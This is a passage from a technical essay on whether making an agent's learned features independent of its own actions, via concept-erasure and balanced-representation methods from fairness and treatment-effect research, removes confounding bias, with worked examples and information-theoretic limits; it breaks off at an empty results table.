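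This edit changes the activations less, in mean square, than any other linear edit that equalises the averages. *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the formula to each layer in turn so that later layers can't use the concept. Its experiments remove gender from the language model BERT and information about parts of speech from larger language models.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) emphasises that equal averages don't guarantee independence. Suppose an activation is always 0 before action 0, and is −1 or 1 equally often before action 1. Its average is 0 for both actions, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but squaring it always reveals the action.

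Removing such nonlinear traces "remains largely an open problem" according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), whose method learns projections of the activations that make the groups' distributions match. Two methods from 2026 use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between many functions of Z and many functions of S. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent, so it would detect the dependence in the squared activation.

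Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, start from the loss

L = HSIC(Z, S) − HSIC(Z, Y)

Obliviator removes dependence on the protected attribute, S, while preserving dependence on the label. These aims conflict, so it works gradually. Each round trains an encoder to reduce dependence on S, then rearranges the features to make the useful information easier for the next encoder to extract.

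Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the second term with a reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖X − k(Z, S)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, S)

The decoder k receives the attribute separately, as in LAFTR. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the attribute S, then Z provably contains everything in X except the attribute. The proof assumes that the information worth keeping is itself independent of the attribute. In a test on short biographies, the method reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance. Another classifier could still predict the person's profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 61% for the better version of Obliviator.

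### From attributes to actions

The terms correspond as follows:

| Fairness research | Evaluating actions |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute S | Action A |
| Other data about the person, X | What the agent knows about the situation, X |
| Label Y | Utility U |
| Predictor g(Z) | Value estimator h(a, Z) |

The last row changes the method as well as the names. A fair predictor should ignore the attribute, so it receives only Z. A value estimator needs the action as a separate input, because with only Z it would give every action the same score. The independence constraint applies to Z alone. In the running example, h(1, Z) should exceed h(0, Z) by one unit for every Z.

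*Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016) builds this separation into the network. A shared encoder computes Z, and each of two treatments has its own output branch. Of the two branches, a patient's record trains only the one for the treatment that the patient received. Separate branches prevent the treatment's influence on the prediction from being lost when Z has many features.

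An action also causes the outcome, which rules out some of the fairness criteria. LAFTR has a version for equalised odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute among people with the same label. It makes sense to compare men and women who repaid their loans. For an agent, the corresponding condition would require Z to be independent of the action among cases with the same utility, but utility is an effect of the action. In the running example, −9 and 1 occur only under action 1, and −10 and 0 only under action 0. Cases with the same utility therefore always have the same action, so the condition would permit any Z. Only the criterion of overall independence can be usefully applied to actions.

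The data also differ, because a fair predictor usually assesses people like those in its training data, while a value estimator has to score combinations of actions and situations that the agent tends to avoid. Each record contains the utility of only the action taken. Shalit and colleagues describe the target distribution as a "topsy-turvy" world in which the patients are the same but doctors tend to prescribe the opposite treatment.

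Finally, the agent chooses the action in response to the situation. The proof by Simai and colleagues assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, and this is false for any policy that depends on relevant facts. They acknowledge that when the assumption fails, it is impossible to erase the attribute completely and preserve everything else. Small departures from the assumption did little damage in their simulation, but the dependence in an agent's data can be large, and it changes whenever the policy does.

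An agent could make the features it has before acting independent of its action, or do the same to a summary it computes after acting or to internal activations that encode a prediction of its own choice.

### Features available before acting

Researchers have built this version for treatment effects. *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) trained representations to reduce the difference between treated and untreated groups. Shalit and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the prediction error on the recorded outcomes and either the MMD or the Wasserstein distance between the groups. They assume that X includes every confounder and note that data alone cannot confirm this.

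The method of Tang and colleagues gives a complete objective for an agent. With utility as the outcome and squared error as the prediction loss, the agent minimises

E[(U − h(A, Z))²] + λ · E[KL(q(z|X) ‖ r(z))] − λ · E[log p(X|Z, A)]

The averages are over records (X, A, U) in the agent's log, with Z drawn from q(z|X). The positive weight λ determines how strongly the objective penalises information about the action. One round of training has five steps:

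1. Take a batch of records from the log.
2. For each record, compute q(z|X) from the situation without using the action, and draw a Z.
3. Predict the utility of the recorded action with h(A, Z), and compare it with the recorded utility.
4. Reconstruct the situation from Z and the action, and measure how far q(z|X) is from the reference distribution.
5. Adjust the encoder, the value estimator and the decoder together to reduce the total.

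To choose an action, the agent computes q(z|X) once for its current situation. For each action, it then averages h(a, Z) over draws of Z, and it picks the action with the highest average. Tang and colleagues compare two treatments in the same way, changing the treatment in h while keeping the distribution of Z fixed. This comparison is valid only if Z still contains everything about the situation that confounds the action and the outcome, and the penalty on mutual information does nothing to ensure that.

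Tang and colleagues tested their method on simulations and a clinical dataset. Applying it to an agent's log of its own choices extends their work. The formulas stay the same, but the agent will later change the policy that produced the log.

Agents usually act many times, and some versions of these methods handle repeated treatment. In the sequential method of Tang and colleagues, a network summarises the patient's history, including earlier treatments, and the encoder computes a new Z at each step. The objective sums the prediction errors and penalties over all steps. Each penalty concerns only the current treatment, so Z can retain information about past ones. The method predicts the next response, such as tumour size, but an agent whose objective includes later rewards would need to predict their total instead. El Bouchattaoui (2025), in *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données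 longitudinales*, uses adversarial training for a similar purpose, balancing a summary of the history with respect to the next treatment.

### Summaries computed after acting

After an agent acts, it can learn things that help it judge the alternatives. A gambler who bets on heads and then sees the coin knows what a bet on tails would have brought. A hindsight statistic summarizes this later information. It needs an independence constraint because the information can also include the action's effects, such as the gambler's winnings, which depend on the bet even though the coin's result doesn't. If the summary contained the winnings, the estimator would wrongly hold them fixed while changing the bet.

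The summary should be independent of the action, given the situation before the action. A player may bet differently at different tables, and the summary can reflect the table as long as it adds no further information about the bet. Researchers working on credit assignment have trained reinforcement-learning agents with constraints of this kind, so this version, unlike the treatment-effect methods, has been built for an agent's own actions.

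### Activations that encode a forecast

A network's activations may reveal which action it is about to take before it has finished comparing the options. Existing concept erasure methods could remove this information, but the experiments in *LEACE* and its nonlinear successors concern concepts such as gender, race and parts of speech. Applying these methods to information about an agent's upcoming choice is a proposed new use.

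An engineer would record the activations before each decision, label them with the action that followed, and compute the LEACE edit from these pairs. The label could instead be the probability the network gave to each action. If the network draws its action at random from those probabilities, the activations have the same covariance with the action as with its probability, because the draw adds only noise. LEACE uses the label only through this covariance, so both labels lead to the same edit.

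The edited activations should go only to the value estimator. If the edit also affected the part of the network that selects actions, it could change the agent's policy, when it was supposed to remove only the forecast of that policy. This arrangement resembles the modular design that Rabinowicz suggests.

Erasure removes facts about the situation that influence the action along with forecasts of the action. Suppose a single activation is 1 when C is present and 0 when C is absent, and averages 0.8 before action 1 and 0.2 before action 0. LEACE, applied to this activation alone, would replace it with 0.5 in every case, and the value estimator would lose the variable it needs for back-door adjustment.

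## Does making features independent of the action remove the bias?

Making features independent of the action does not remove the bias. If a summary Z is exactly independent of the action, adjusting for Z still returns the conditional value, including its bias. Balancing methods for treatment effects were developed for a different problem, and they assume that the recorded data already contain every confounder.

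### The central identity

An agent that values an action by means of Z first estimates E[U|a,z], the average utility of the action at each value of Z. It then averages these figures according to how common each value of Z is overall. This is back-door adjustment with Z in place of the confounder:

V_Z(a) = Σ_z P(z) · E[U|a,z]

If Z is independent of the action, P(z) equals P(z|a) for every z, so

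V_Z(a) = Σ_z P(z|a) · E[U|a,z] = E[U|a]

The last step holds because the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. In the running example, where a hidden condition C lowers utility by 10 and makes action 1 more likely, every independent Z gives −7 for action 1 and −2 for action 0. The correct values are −4 and −5.

The bias is the same whether the engineer made Z independent of the action with an adversary, a distance penalty or an erasure formula, and whatever else Z contains. Suppose a coin toss, unrelated to C or the action, adds one unit to utility for heads and subtracts one for tails. If Z records the toss, the agent estimates −6 for action 1 after heads and −8 after tails. These estimates predict individual results better than a constant −7, but their average is still −7.

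### Features that are almost independent

Training rarely makes Z exactly independent, so it matters how far an almost independent Z can move the estimate. Subtracting the conditional value from the adjusted one gives

V_Z(a) − E[U|a] = Σ_z [P(z) − P(z|a)] · E[U|a,z]

The differences in square brackets add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every E[U|a,z] therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and a convenient constant is the midpoint between the highest and lowest of them. After that, no term E[U|a,z] is further from zero than half the range R between the highest and the lowest. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so

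|V_Z(a) − E[U|a]| ≤ R · TV(P(Z), P(Z|a))

If Z is C itself, action 1 has an average utility of −9 or 1, depending on C, so R is 10. C has probability 0.5 overall and 0.8 when the agent takes action 1, so the distance is 0.3. The limit is 10 × 0.3 = 3, which is exactly the shift from −7 to −4 that adjusting for C produces.

The whole correction depends on the distance between P(Z) and P(Z|a), which is what independence training reduces. The effect is visible if Z is an imperfect copy of C that is wrong in a fixed share of cases:

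| Error rate of Z | Information about the action | Value of action 1 | Value of action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 bits | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| 10% | 0.17 bits | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| 20% | 0.10 bits | −6.2 | −2.8 |
| 50% | 0 bits | −7.0 | −2.0 |

The estimates get worse as Z becomes more independent of the action. An error rate of about 3% is enough to make action 0 look better than action 1.

### Why researchers proposed balancing

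Johansson, Shalit and Sontag, whose treatment-effect networks appeared in the previous section, assumed that the recorded data X include every confounder. In that case E[U|a,x] equals E[U|do(a),x], so a flexible model with unlimited data would get the right answer without balancing.

Making features independent of the action is meant to help when data is limited. A hospital that gives expensive treatments mainly to very ill patients has few records of healthy patients who received them. A network trained on these records fits the very ill patients well but has to extrapolate to the healthy ones. It has to extrapolate less if its features have similar distributions in treated and untreated patients. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) describes the benefit as lower variance, meaning estimates that depend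 less on which patients happen to be in the sample.

The theory compares two kinds of prediction error. The factual risk, R_F, is the average error on the actions the agent actually took. The counterfactual risk, R_CF, is the average error if someone assigned the same mix of actions without regard to the situation. The bounds have the form

R_CF ≤ R_F + λ · D

Here D is the average distance between the feature distributions under different actions. The factor λ depends on the size of the prediction loss or on how steeply it changes with the features. Since an agent can measure R_F on its own records, a small D seems to guarantee good predictions for actions it didn't take.

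Tang and colleagues derive a version with mutual information in three steps:

1. For each action, the gap between the two risks is at most 2λ times the total variation distance between P(Z|a) and P(Z), where λ is the largest expected loss at any Z.
2. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the measure of difference that also appears in their training objective.
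3. The average of KL over all actions is the mutual information, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

The result is

|R_CF − R_F| ≤ √2 · λ · √I(Z;A)

with the information in natural units, of which one bit is about 0.69. If Z contains no information about the action, the two risks are equal.

### What the bounds assume

The conflict between this bound and the identity is easy to see when Z is constant. Z then contains no information about the action, so the bound implies that the gap is zero. The agent estimates −7 for action 1, and its squared error on the recorded cases is 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16. If someone set the action to 1 in every case, C would be present in half of them, and the error would be 0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 8² = 34. The errors for action 0 are the same, so the real gap is 34 − 16 = 18.

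The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that Z accounts for all the confounding, meaning that once Z is known, the action provides no further information about the utility that either action would bring. A constant Z violates this assumption, because C is still more common in cases with action 1.

The theorem's assumption cannot hold together with perfect independence, I(Z;A) = 0, if the action and these potential utilities are related. Suppose Z carries no information about the action, and the potential utilities add none once Z is known. Then the potential utilities carry no information about the action on their own either, so the conditional value was already correct and the agent had no bias to remove.

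Johansson, Shalit and Sontag instead assumed an invertible representation, from which X can be recovered exactly. In *CAETC*, Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney (2026) prove a similar bound for treatments over time. Their distance term is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, and their theorem also requires invertibility.

An invertible Z retains every confounder in X, so it avoids the identity. But it contains exactly as much information about the action as X does. An invertible encoder can reduce only measures that depend on the scale of the features. If Z represents C as 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups falls from 0.6 to 0.06, although Z still determines C. The loss now changes ten times as fast with Z, so λ is ten times larger and the bound is no tighter.

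According to Melnychuk and colleagues, most methods don't enforce the invertibility that the theory assumes, because a smaller summary often predicts better from limited data even if it loses some confounding information.

### Which information can an encoder discard?

Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) call a representation Z valid for estimating treatment effects if it meets two conditions. First, the effect for people with the same Z must equal the effect for each of them given all the recorded data. Otherwise the estimate averages over people who respond differently, which is called a loss of heterogeneity. Second, the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same Z must equal the effect for people with that Z. They call a failure of this condition representation-induced confounding bias.

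They divide the recorded data into four kinds of variable. One of these, the instrument, influences the action and affects the outcome only through the action.

| Discarded information | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Noise | None |
| Instruments | None |
| Variables that predict only the outcome | Loss of heterogeneity |
| Confounders | Loss of heterogeneity and confounding bias |

An instrument might be a scheduling flag that makes the agent choose action 1 more often at some hours, if the hour has no other influence on the result. The proposal works for this flag, because an encoder can remove it without harm and Z then contains less information about the action. But C also predicts the action, so a penalty on action information applies to C as well as to the instrument. Melnychuk and colleagues note that in practice we usually don't know which variables are of which kind.

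The table has exceptions. A representation that consists of the expected outcome under each action is valid even if it omits the confounders. Discarding parts of both the instruments and the outcome predictors can create a bias if Z keeps a variable that both influence, though the paper describes this as rare in real studies.

Their paper also mentions the propensity score, the probability of the action given all the recorded data. This single number doesn't preserve how the effect varies between cases, but adjusting for it removes the confounding from the average effect. In the running example, the score is 0.8 when C is present and 0.2 when it is absent, so it reveals whether C is present. The most compact summary of the confounding is therefore a prediction of the action, which an action-independent encoder has to discard.

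The prediction loss partly protects confounders from being removed. Suppose the objective is squared error plus λ times the information about the action in bits. Compared with passing on nothing, passing on C reduces the prediction error from 16 to 0 and adds a penalty of 0.28λ, so it lowers the total loss as long as λ is below about 58. Keeping a scheduling flag does not reduce the prediction error, so any positive λ is enough to remove it. A light penalty can therefore be harmless or useful, but a heavy one removes the confounder.

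A lower λ is enough to discard a weak confounder. If C lowered utility by 1 instead of 10, omitting it would cause an error of 0.16, and a λ above about 0.6 would discard it. The conditional values would then be 0.2 for action 1 and −0.2 for action 0, a difference of 0.4 instead of the correct 1.

Melnychuk and colleagues also offer a way to check a representation after it has been learned. They compare the probability of the action given all the recorded data with its probability given Z alone, and use the discrepancy to calculate upper and lower limits on the treatment effect. Policies that used these limits to defer some decisions made fewer errors than policies that relied on the original estimates. An agent that records the probabilities its policy assigns to actions already has one of the two probabilities needed for this comparison. The check cannot detect a confounder that is missing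 from the records.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the features

Another approach leaves the features alone and corrects the value estimates. *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) combines learned representations with Neyman-orthogonal methods, which use a training loss chosen so that small errors in the preliminary estimates have almost no effect on the final one.

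One such method, the DR-learner, gives each recorded case a corrected score for action a:

score = μ_a(X) + [A = a] · (U − μ_a(X)) / π_a(X)

In this formula, μ_a(X) is a preliminary prediction of utility and π_a(X) is the probability of the action given the recorded data. The bracket is 1 if the agent took action a and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how wrong the prediction was and gives more weight to cases where the action was unlikely.

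The running example shows how much this can repair. Suppose the preliminary model predicts −7 for action 1 in every case, as it would with an action-independent Z, but the agent's log contains C and the action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A thousand cases then have these scores for action 1:

| Recorded case | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C present, took action 1 | 400 | −7 + (−2)/0.8 = −9.5 |
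| C absent, took action 1 | 100 | −7 + 8/0.2 = 33 |
| Took action 0 | 500 | −7 |

The average score is −4, the correct interventional value. If the probabilities were wrong but the preliminary predictions were right, the second term would average zero and the average score would still be correct. This property is called double robustness. When both estimates are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors, so it is usually much smaller than either.

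The drawback is high variance when the agent seldom took the action, as with the score of 33 for a case with a utility of 1. Melnychuk and colleagues ignored the correction term in their experiments wherever the estimated probability of the action was below 0.05.

Their procedure first trains a network to produce a representation, then estimates μ and π from the full data, and finally fits a model to predict the corrected scores from the representation. The representation can then be small, or even independent of the action, without causing confounding bias, because the correction still uses all the recorded confounders. With a constant Z, the procedure recovers −4 and −5, but not how the values differ between cases with and without C.

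This method suits agents well because a program that draws its actions at random from calculated probabilities can record those probabilities exactly, whereas a hospital has to estimate how likely its doctors were to prescribe a treatment. Double robustness then protects the agent's estimates of average values even if its preliminary predictions are poor. Applying the method to an agent's own log extends a result about treatments, and it still requires a record of whatever determined the probabilities.

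### When does balancing help?

In their 2026 paper, Melnychuk and colleagues ask whether balancing can replace the orthogonal correction. They first show that as the weight on the balancing penalty grows without limit, the encoder that minimises the total loss makes Z constant. A model trained on a constant Z estimates the average outcome among people who received each treatment instead of the intended average if everyone received it, which is the simplest case of the earlier identity.

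Melnychuk and colleagues then examine how moderate balancing changes the features. The prediction loss tends to stretch regions of the data where outcomes vary a lot, because stretching makes them easier to fit with a smooth function. The balancing penalty tends to compress regions where one of the actions is rare, because those regions contribute most to the distance between the groups. These effects conflict unless outcomes vary little in the regions with little overlap, a condition they call the "low overlap – low heterogeneity" assumption. Instruments satisfy it because they make an action rare without affecting the outcome.

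When an agent chooses well, making features independent of the action is likely to discard information needed to compare actions. Such an agent avoids an action in situations where it would do harm, so the action is rarest where its value differs most from its usual value. For example, a driver almost never accelerates towards a pedestrian. Giving similar features to situations with and without a pedestrian would help to balance the features across accelerating and braking, but it would also remove the fact that matters most to the comparison.

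### The experimental evidence

Melnychuk and colleagues compared their method with ten balanced networks on 77 datasets that combine real background data with simulated outcomes. Adding the orthogonal correction improved the estimated treatment effects in 64% to 78% of runs, depending on the network and the type of correction. But it also improved the estimates of networks without balancing, in 67% to 69% of runs for TARNet and 79% to 84% for another network. These results support the correction, but they don't isolate the effect of balancing.

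Their other experiments test this more directly. On image data, the correction reduced TARNet's error in the treatment effect by 0.017. It reduced the error of two balanced versions of TARNet by more, 0.023 with MMD and 0.035 with the Wasserstein distance, which suggests that balancing had added errors for the correction to repair. Balancing also did harm, even with invertible networks, on simulated data where outcomes vary as much in regions of low overlap as elsewhere.

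Balancing helped on the IHDP dataset, a standard benchmark with 747 records from a programme for infants. For some penalty weights, a balanced network even did better than the orthogonal correction. One of the two outcomes in this dataset is a simple linear function and there is little overlap, so the assumption partly holds. However, the best weight differed for each estimated quantity, and no one can reliably choose it from observational data, because testing it requires the missing outcomes.

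The best recent results for balancing come from methods that combine it with other improvements. Tang and colleagues measured the error in individual treatment effects on simulations with 2 to 18 treatment dimensions, and their method had a smaller error than TARNet at four of the seven sizes. It was also the most accurate method with 200, 500 and 1,000 dimensions, where its errors were 1.18, 3.44 and 8.34, compared with 1.30, 3.65 and 8.59 for TARNet. At each of the smaller sizes, though, TARNet was more accurate than both of its versions with distance-based balancing.

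They also applied the method to an American health survey with 82 medications and exposures. It predicted the recorded outcomes with an error of 0.029, compared with 0.094 for TARNet. Nobody knows the counterfactual outcomes, so this result doesn't show whether the estimated effects are correct. The method came second on a measure of how well each method identified people who would benefit.

The sequential results look even stronger. In simulations over ten time steps, the version for repeated treatments estimated individual effects with errors of 0.03 to 0.15, compared with 0.12 to 1.67 for TARNet. But Tang and colleagues gave the information penalty a weight of only 0.00001 in these tests. The network also has a different structure from the other models, including a memory of earlier steps, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the penalty caused the improvement.

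Nguyen and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their network, CAETC, balances its summary of a patient's history across possible next treatments. Other parts of the network must reconstruct the current treatment and measurements from that summary, which makes it partly invertible. They trained the network on simulated lung cancer patients whose treatment depended strongly on their condition, and tested it on patients whose treatment did not. Adding the balancing penalty reduced the average error over five steps from 9.43 to 8.89, but results varied between runs by about this much or more, so the gain is uncertain.

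Nguyen and colleagues also tested two older balanced methods on simulated treatments for real intensive-care patients. One of them, the counterfactual recurrent network, is an ordinary recurrent network with adversarial balancing added. Its average error was 0.578, compared with 0.554 for the ordinary network and 0.535 for CAETC. The researchers attribute the older methods' poor results to a loss of information about the patients during adversarial training.

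Comparisons of similar networks with and without balancing, or with a weaker and stronger penalty, give a mixed picture. The errors are comparable only within each row:

| Comparison | Error with less or no balancing | Error with more balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, CAETC | 9.43 | 8.89 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, older recurrent network | 0.554 | 0.578 |
| Tang and colleagues, TARNet and its Wasserstein version, 18 dimensions | 0.490 | 0.806 |
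| Tang and colleagues, own method, penalty raised from 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Tang and colleagues, own method, penalty raised from 0.00001 to 10 | 0.154 | 0.681 |

The last two rows use simulations with two treatment dimensions, in which dependence between Z and the treatment fell by more than three quarters as the penalty rose from its lowest to its highest value. The most independent features were also the least accurate, as expected from the identity when the features contain confounders.

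*Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (Murakami, Hattori and Kubota, 2025) extends balancing to people who receive several treatments at once, such as customers who see more than one promotion. Its network did better than all the competing methods in three simulations. The network also learns which combinations of treatments have similar effects and shares information between them, so some of the improvement may come from this sharing rather than from balancing.

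All of these methods assume that the data include the confounders, and none of the results shows that balancing removes bias caused by a confounder missing from the data. The gains fit the original purpose of balancing, to make better use of limited data.

### Agents with no such bias to remove

An agent has no confounding bias to remove if its choices depend only on information it has recorded and uses in its estimates. Schulte and Poupart rely on this condition to argue that an agent learning from its own experience is normally safe from confounding. They call it observation-equivalence, meaning that the policy that produced the data and the policy learned from them rely on the same observations.

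In a causal diagram, the probability of a complete case is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The action's factor is P(a | causes of a). Intervening on the action deletes this factor and leaves the others unchanged. If an estimate holds all the causes of the action fixed, this factor is the same in every case being compared, so it cancels and the conditional and interventional values are equal.

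The other half of the argument is that rewards come after actions, so a reward can't have caused the action before it. Only a shared cause could then make the two values differ, and the estimate already accounts for every cause of the action.

An agent can satisfy this condition without learning online. Programs often store past experience in a buffer and train later policies on it, which is harmless if the earlier policies used the same observations. Learning from others can also be safe when nothing relevant is hidden. For example, AlphaGo began by learning from records of expert Go games, where the whole board is visible to the players and to anyone who studies the game later.

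The coach who sees a player's position but not his health fails the condition. According to Schulte and Poupart, hidden causes like this are a danger only when an agent learns from a fixed set of records and wants to evaluate a policy other than the one that produced them.

A program whose log omits an input that affected its choices is in the same position as the coach. It can restore the condition by logging the missing input, such as a stored memory or a user's instruction, and giving it to the value estimator. For estimating average values, it is enough to log the exact probabilities from which the program drew its action, for the same reason that it is enough to adjust for the propensity score.

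Making the features independent of the action would create the bias it is meant to remove if the agent already satisfies the condition. When C is in the agent's records and its estimator uses C, the agent finds that action 1 is better by one unit whether C is present or absent. An encoder that makes the features independent of the action removes C from what the estimator can use, and the agent then gets −7 and −2. If C was never in the records, and nothing else in them could stand in for it, the agent gets −7 and −2 with or without the encoder.

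## How much useful information must an action-independent representation give up?

An action-independent representation must give up at least as much information about a fact as that fact contains about the action. Often it must give up much more, and sometimes all the information about the fact. The proofs come from research on privacy, fairness and concept erasure, where the representation must be independent of a private or protected attribute, but they hold for any variable, including an agent's action.

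### The basic limit

The entropy of C, written H(C), is the average number of bits needed to specify it. H(C|A) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the action. For any Z,

I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;C,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;C|A)

The inequality holds because Z contains at least as much information about C and A together as about C alone. If Z is independent of the action, I(Z;A) is zero. The other term can't exceed the uncertainty about C that remains once the action is known, so

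I(Z;C) ≤ H(C|A) = H(C) − I(C;A)

In the running example, the hidden condition C has an entropy of 1 bit and contains 0.28 bits of information about the action A. An action-independent Z can therefore keep at most 0.72 bits about C. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the same limit for erasing a concept from a network's representations. It also shows that an encoder reaches this limit only if Z and A together determine the original data.

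### When nothing can survive

In the running example, an encoder that sees only C can't keep 0.72 bits, or any information at all. Suppose it produces some output z with probability p when C is present and q when C is absent. C is present in 80% of the cases with action 1 and 20% of the cases with action 0, so

P(z|A=1) − P(z|A=0) = (0.8p + 0.2q) − (0.2p + 0.8q) = 0.6(p − q)

Independence requires this difference to be zero, so p must equal q for every output, and Z then contains no information about C. Adding noise doesn't help, because p and q already allow for any amount of randomness. The same argument works for every two-valued C that is correlated with the action.

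Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, give the general condition for releasing data without revealing anything about a private fact, and study how much can be released. For an agent, the condition depends on a matrix P with a row for each action and a column for each state of C, where each entry is the probability of that action in that state. Z can keep some information about C if and only if P has a non-trivial null space, which means that Pv = 0 for some vector v that isn't all zeros. Each column of P adds up to 1, so the entries of v must add up to 0, and v therefore describes a way to shift probability between states of C without changing how often the agent takes each action.

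*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) expresses the condition through correlations between functions of the two variables. In those terms, Z can keep some information about C while staying independent of the action if and only if some non-constant score f(C) has the same average whichever action the agent took. If such a score exists, it can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the encoder can output 1 with probability f(C) and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is then the same for every action but still depends on C. Conversely, if Z depends on C but not on the action, the probability of some output given C is such a score.

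Such a score always exists if C has more states than the agent has actions, because there are then more unknowns than equations. For example, an agent with two actions can always keep some information about a three-valued fact. An agent with as many actions as C has states usually can't keep any information about C, so independence requires agents with many distinct actions to give up more.

Continuous controls can be just as restrictive. Suppose a controller measures a temperature and sets a heater to a multiple of it plus random noise, where the temperature and the noise are both Gaussian. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that no encoder that sees only the temperature can keep any information about it while remaining independent of the heater setting. This is because two different temperature distributions always produce different distributions of heater settings, although the noise can make the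 difference smaller.

### A fact with three states

Now let C be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the agent take action 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The feature "C equals 1" is independent of the action, because the agent takes action 1 half the time whether or not C equals 1. This feature keeps 0.92 of C's 1.58 bits of entropy.

No action-independent feature computed from C keeps more. Rassouli and Gündüz show how to find the best one with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

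1. Find every distribution of C that would make the two actions as common as they are now. Here these are the distributions (1/3 + t, 1/3 − 2t, 1/3 + t).
2. Find the extreme cases, where some probability reaches zero. These are (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2).
3. Mix the extremes so that they average to the true distribution and leave as little uncertainty about C as possible. Here the only possible weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

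Each extreme is what someone would believe about C after seeing one value of Z. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits in a third of cases and 1 bit in the rest, which averages 0.67 bits. Z therefore carries 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits about C, after rounding. The basic limit is higher, at 1.40 bits, but no encoder that sees only C can reach it.

This result depends on the exact probabilities. If the agent took action 1 with probability 0.6 when C is 1, "C equals 1" would no longer be independent of the action. The best feature would then keep 0.73 bits, and the encoder would have to choose some of its outputs at random.

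If the agent acts the same way in two states, the encoder can also record in Z which of them occurred. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that the best encoder keeps at least this much information and may keep more. In the three-state example, the policy treats every state differently, so there are no such pairs, yet Z still keeps 0.92 bits.

Z does not show whether C is 0 or 2, the distinction to which the policy responds most strongly. Suppose each unit of C lowers utility by 5, and action 1 still yields one more unit of utility than action 0. When C is 1, an agent using Z estimates the utilities correctly, as −4 for action 1 and −5 for action 0. When C is 0 or 2, it estimates −7 for action 1 and −2 for action 0, because Z has discarded the confounder.

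### What a small leak buys

Exact independence can require giving up much of the information in C, even if C contains little information about the action. Rassouli and Gündüz give an example that would fit an agent in one of three situations, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The agent takes action 1 with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. The situation has an entropy of 1.49 bits, of which only 0.05 bits are information about the action. But an encoder that removes all of those 0.05 bits can keep only 0.51 bits about the situation. If it may reveal a very small amount of information about the action, it can keep at least 43 times that amount in additional information about the situation.

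*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses two general limits on how much an encoder reveals about the action A when independence is imperfect. An encoder that keeps u bits about C must reveal at least u − H(C|A) bits about A. The best encoder need not reveal more than u · I(C;A)/H(C) bits, because it can pass on C unchanged in a random fraction of cases and output a blank in the rest.

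In the running example, this simple encoder is the best one that sees only C. Every bit it keeps about C reveals 0.28 bits about the action. The proof uses a result of Rassouli and Gündüz, who show that the best possible exchange rate is the largest value of

KL(q_C ‖ p_C) / KL(q_A ‖ p_A)

Here p_C and p_A are the actual distributions of C and the action, q_C is any other distribution of C, and q_A is the distribution of actions that q_C would produce. In the running example, the ratio is largest when q_C makes C certain. The ratio is then 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

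A noisy copy of C is less efficient than an encoder that sometimes outputs a blank. A copy that is wrong in 10% of cases keeps 0.53 bits about C and reveals 0.17 bits about the action. An encoder that outputs C in 53% of cases and a blank otherwise also keeps 0.53 bits about C, but reveals only 0.15 bits about the action.

### A lower bound on prediction errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a bound on how many mistakes a predictor makes, which a measure of information in bits doesn't directly show. The bound applies to any predictor of a yes-or-no fact Y that satisfies demographic parity, meaning it outputs "yes" equally often in two groups. Every predictor that uses only an action-independent Z satisfies parity when the two groups are the cases with action 0 and the cases with action 1.

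Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of cases in the two groups where Y is true, and let q be the predictor's rate of "yes" outputs. If 80% of the cases in a group are true and the predictor outputs "yes" in only 50%, it must be wrong in at least 30%. In general, the error rate in a group is at least the difference between the two shares. Adding the groups gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

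The last step holds because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q can't be shorter than going directly.

In the running example, the shares for C are 0.2 and 0.8, so if a predictor of C uses an action-independent Z, its two error rates add up to at least 0.6. If the encoder sees only C, Z contains no information about C, and the error rates always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

If Z is only approximately independent, the lower bound falls by the total variation distance between the distributions of Z in the two groups. With the 10% noisy copy, this distance is 0.48 and the bound falls to 0.12, below the actual sum of 0.2.

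Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off with adversarial training on the income-prediction task that Creager also used, with gender again as the protected attribute. They increased the weight on the adversary's loss in steps:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Difference in rates of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
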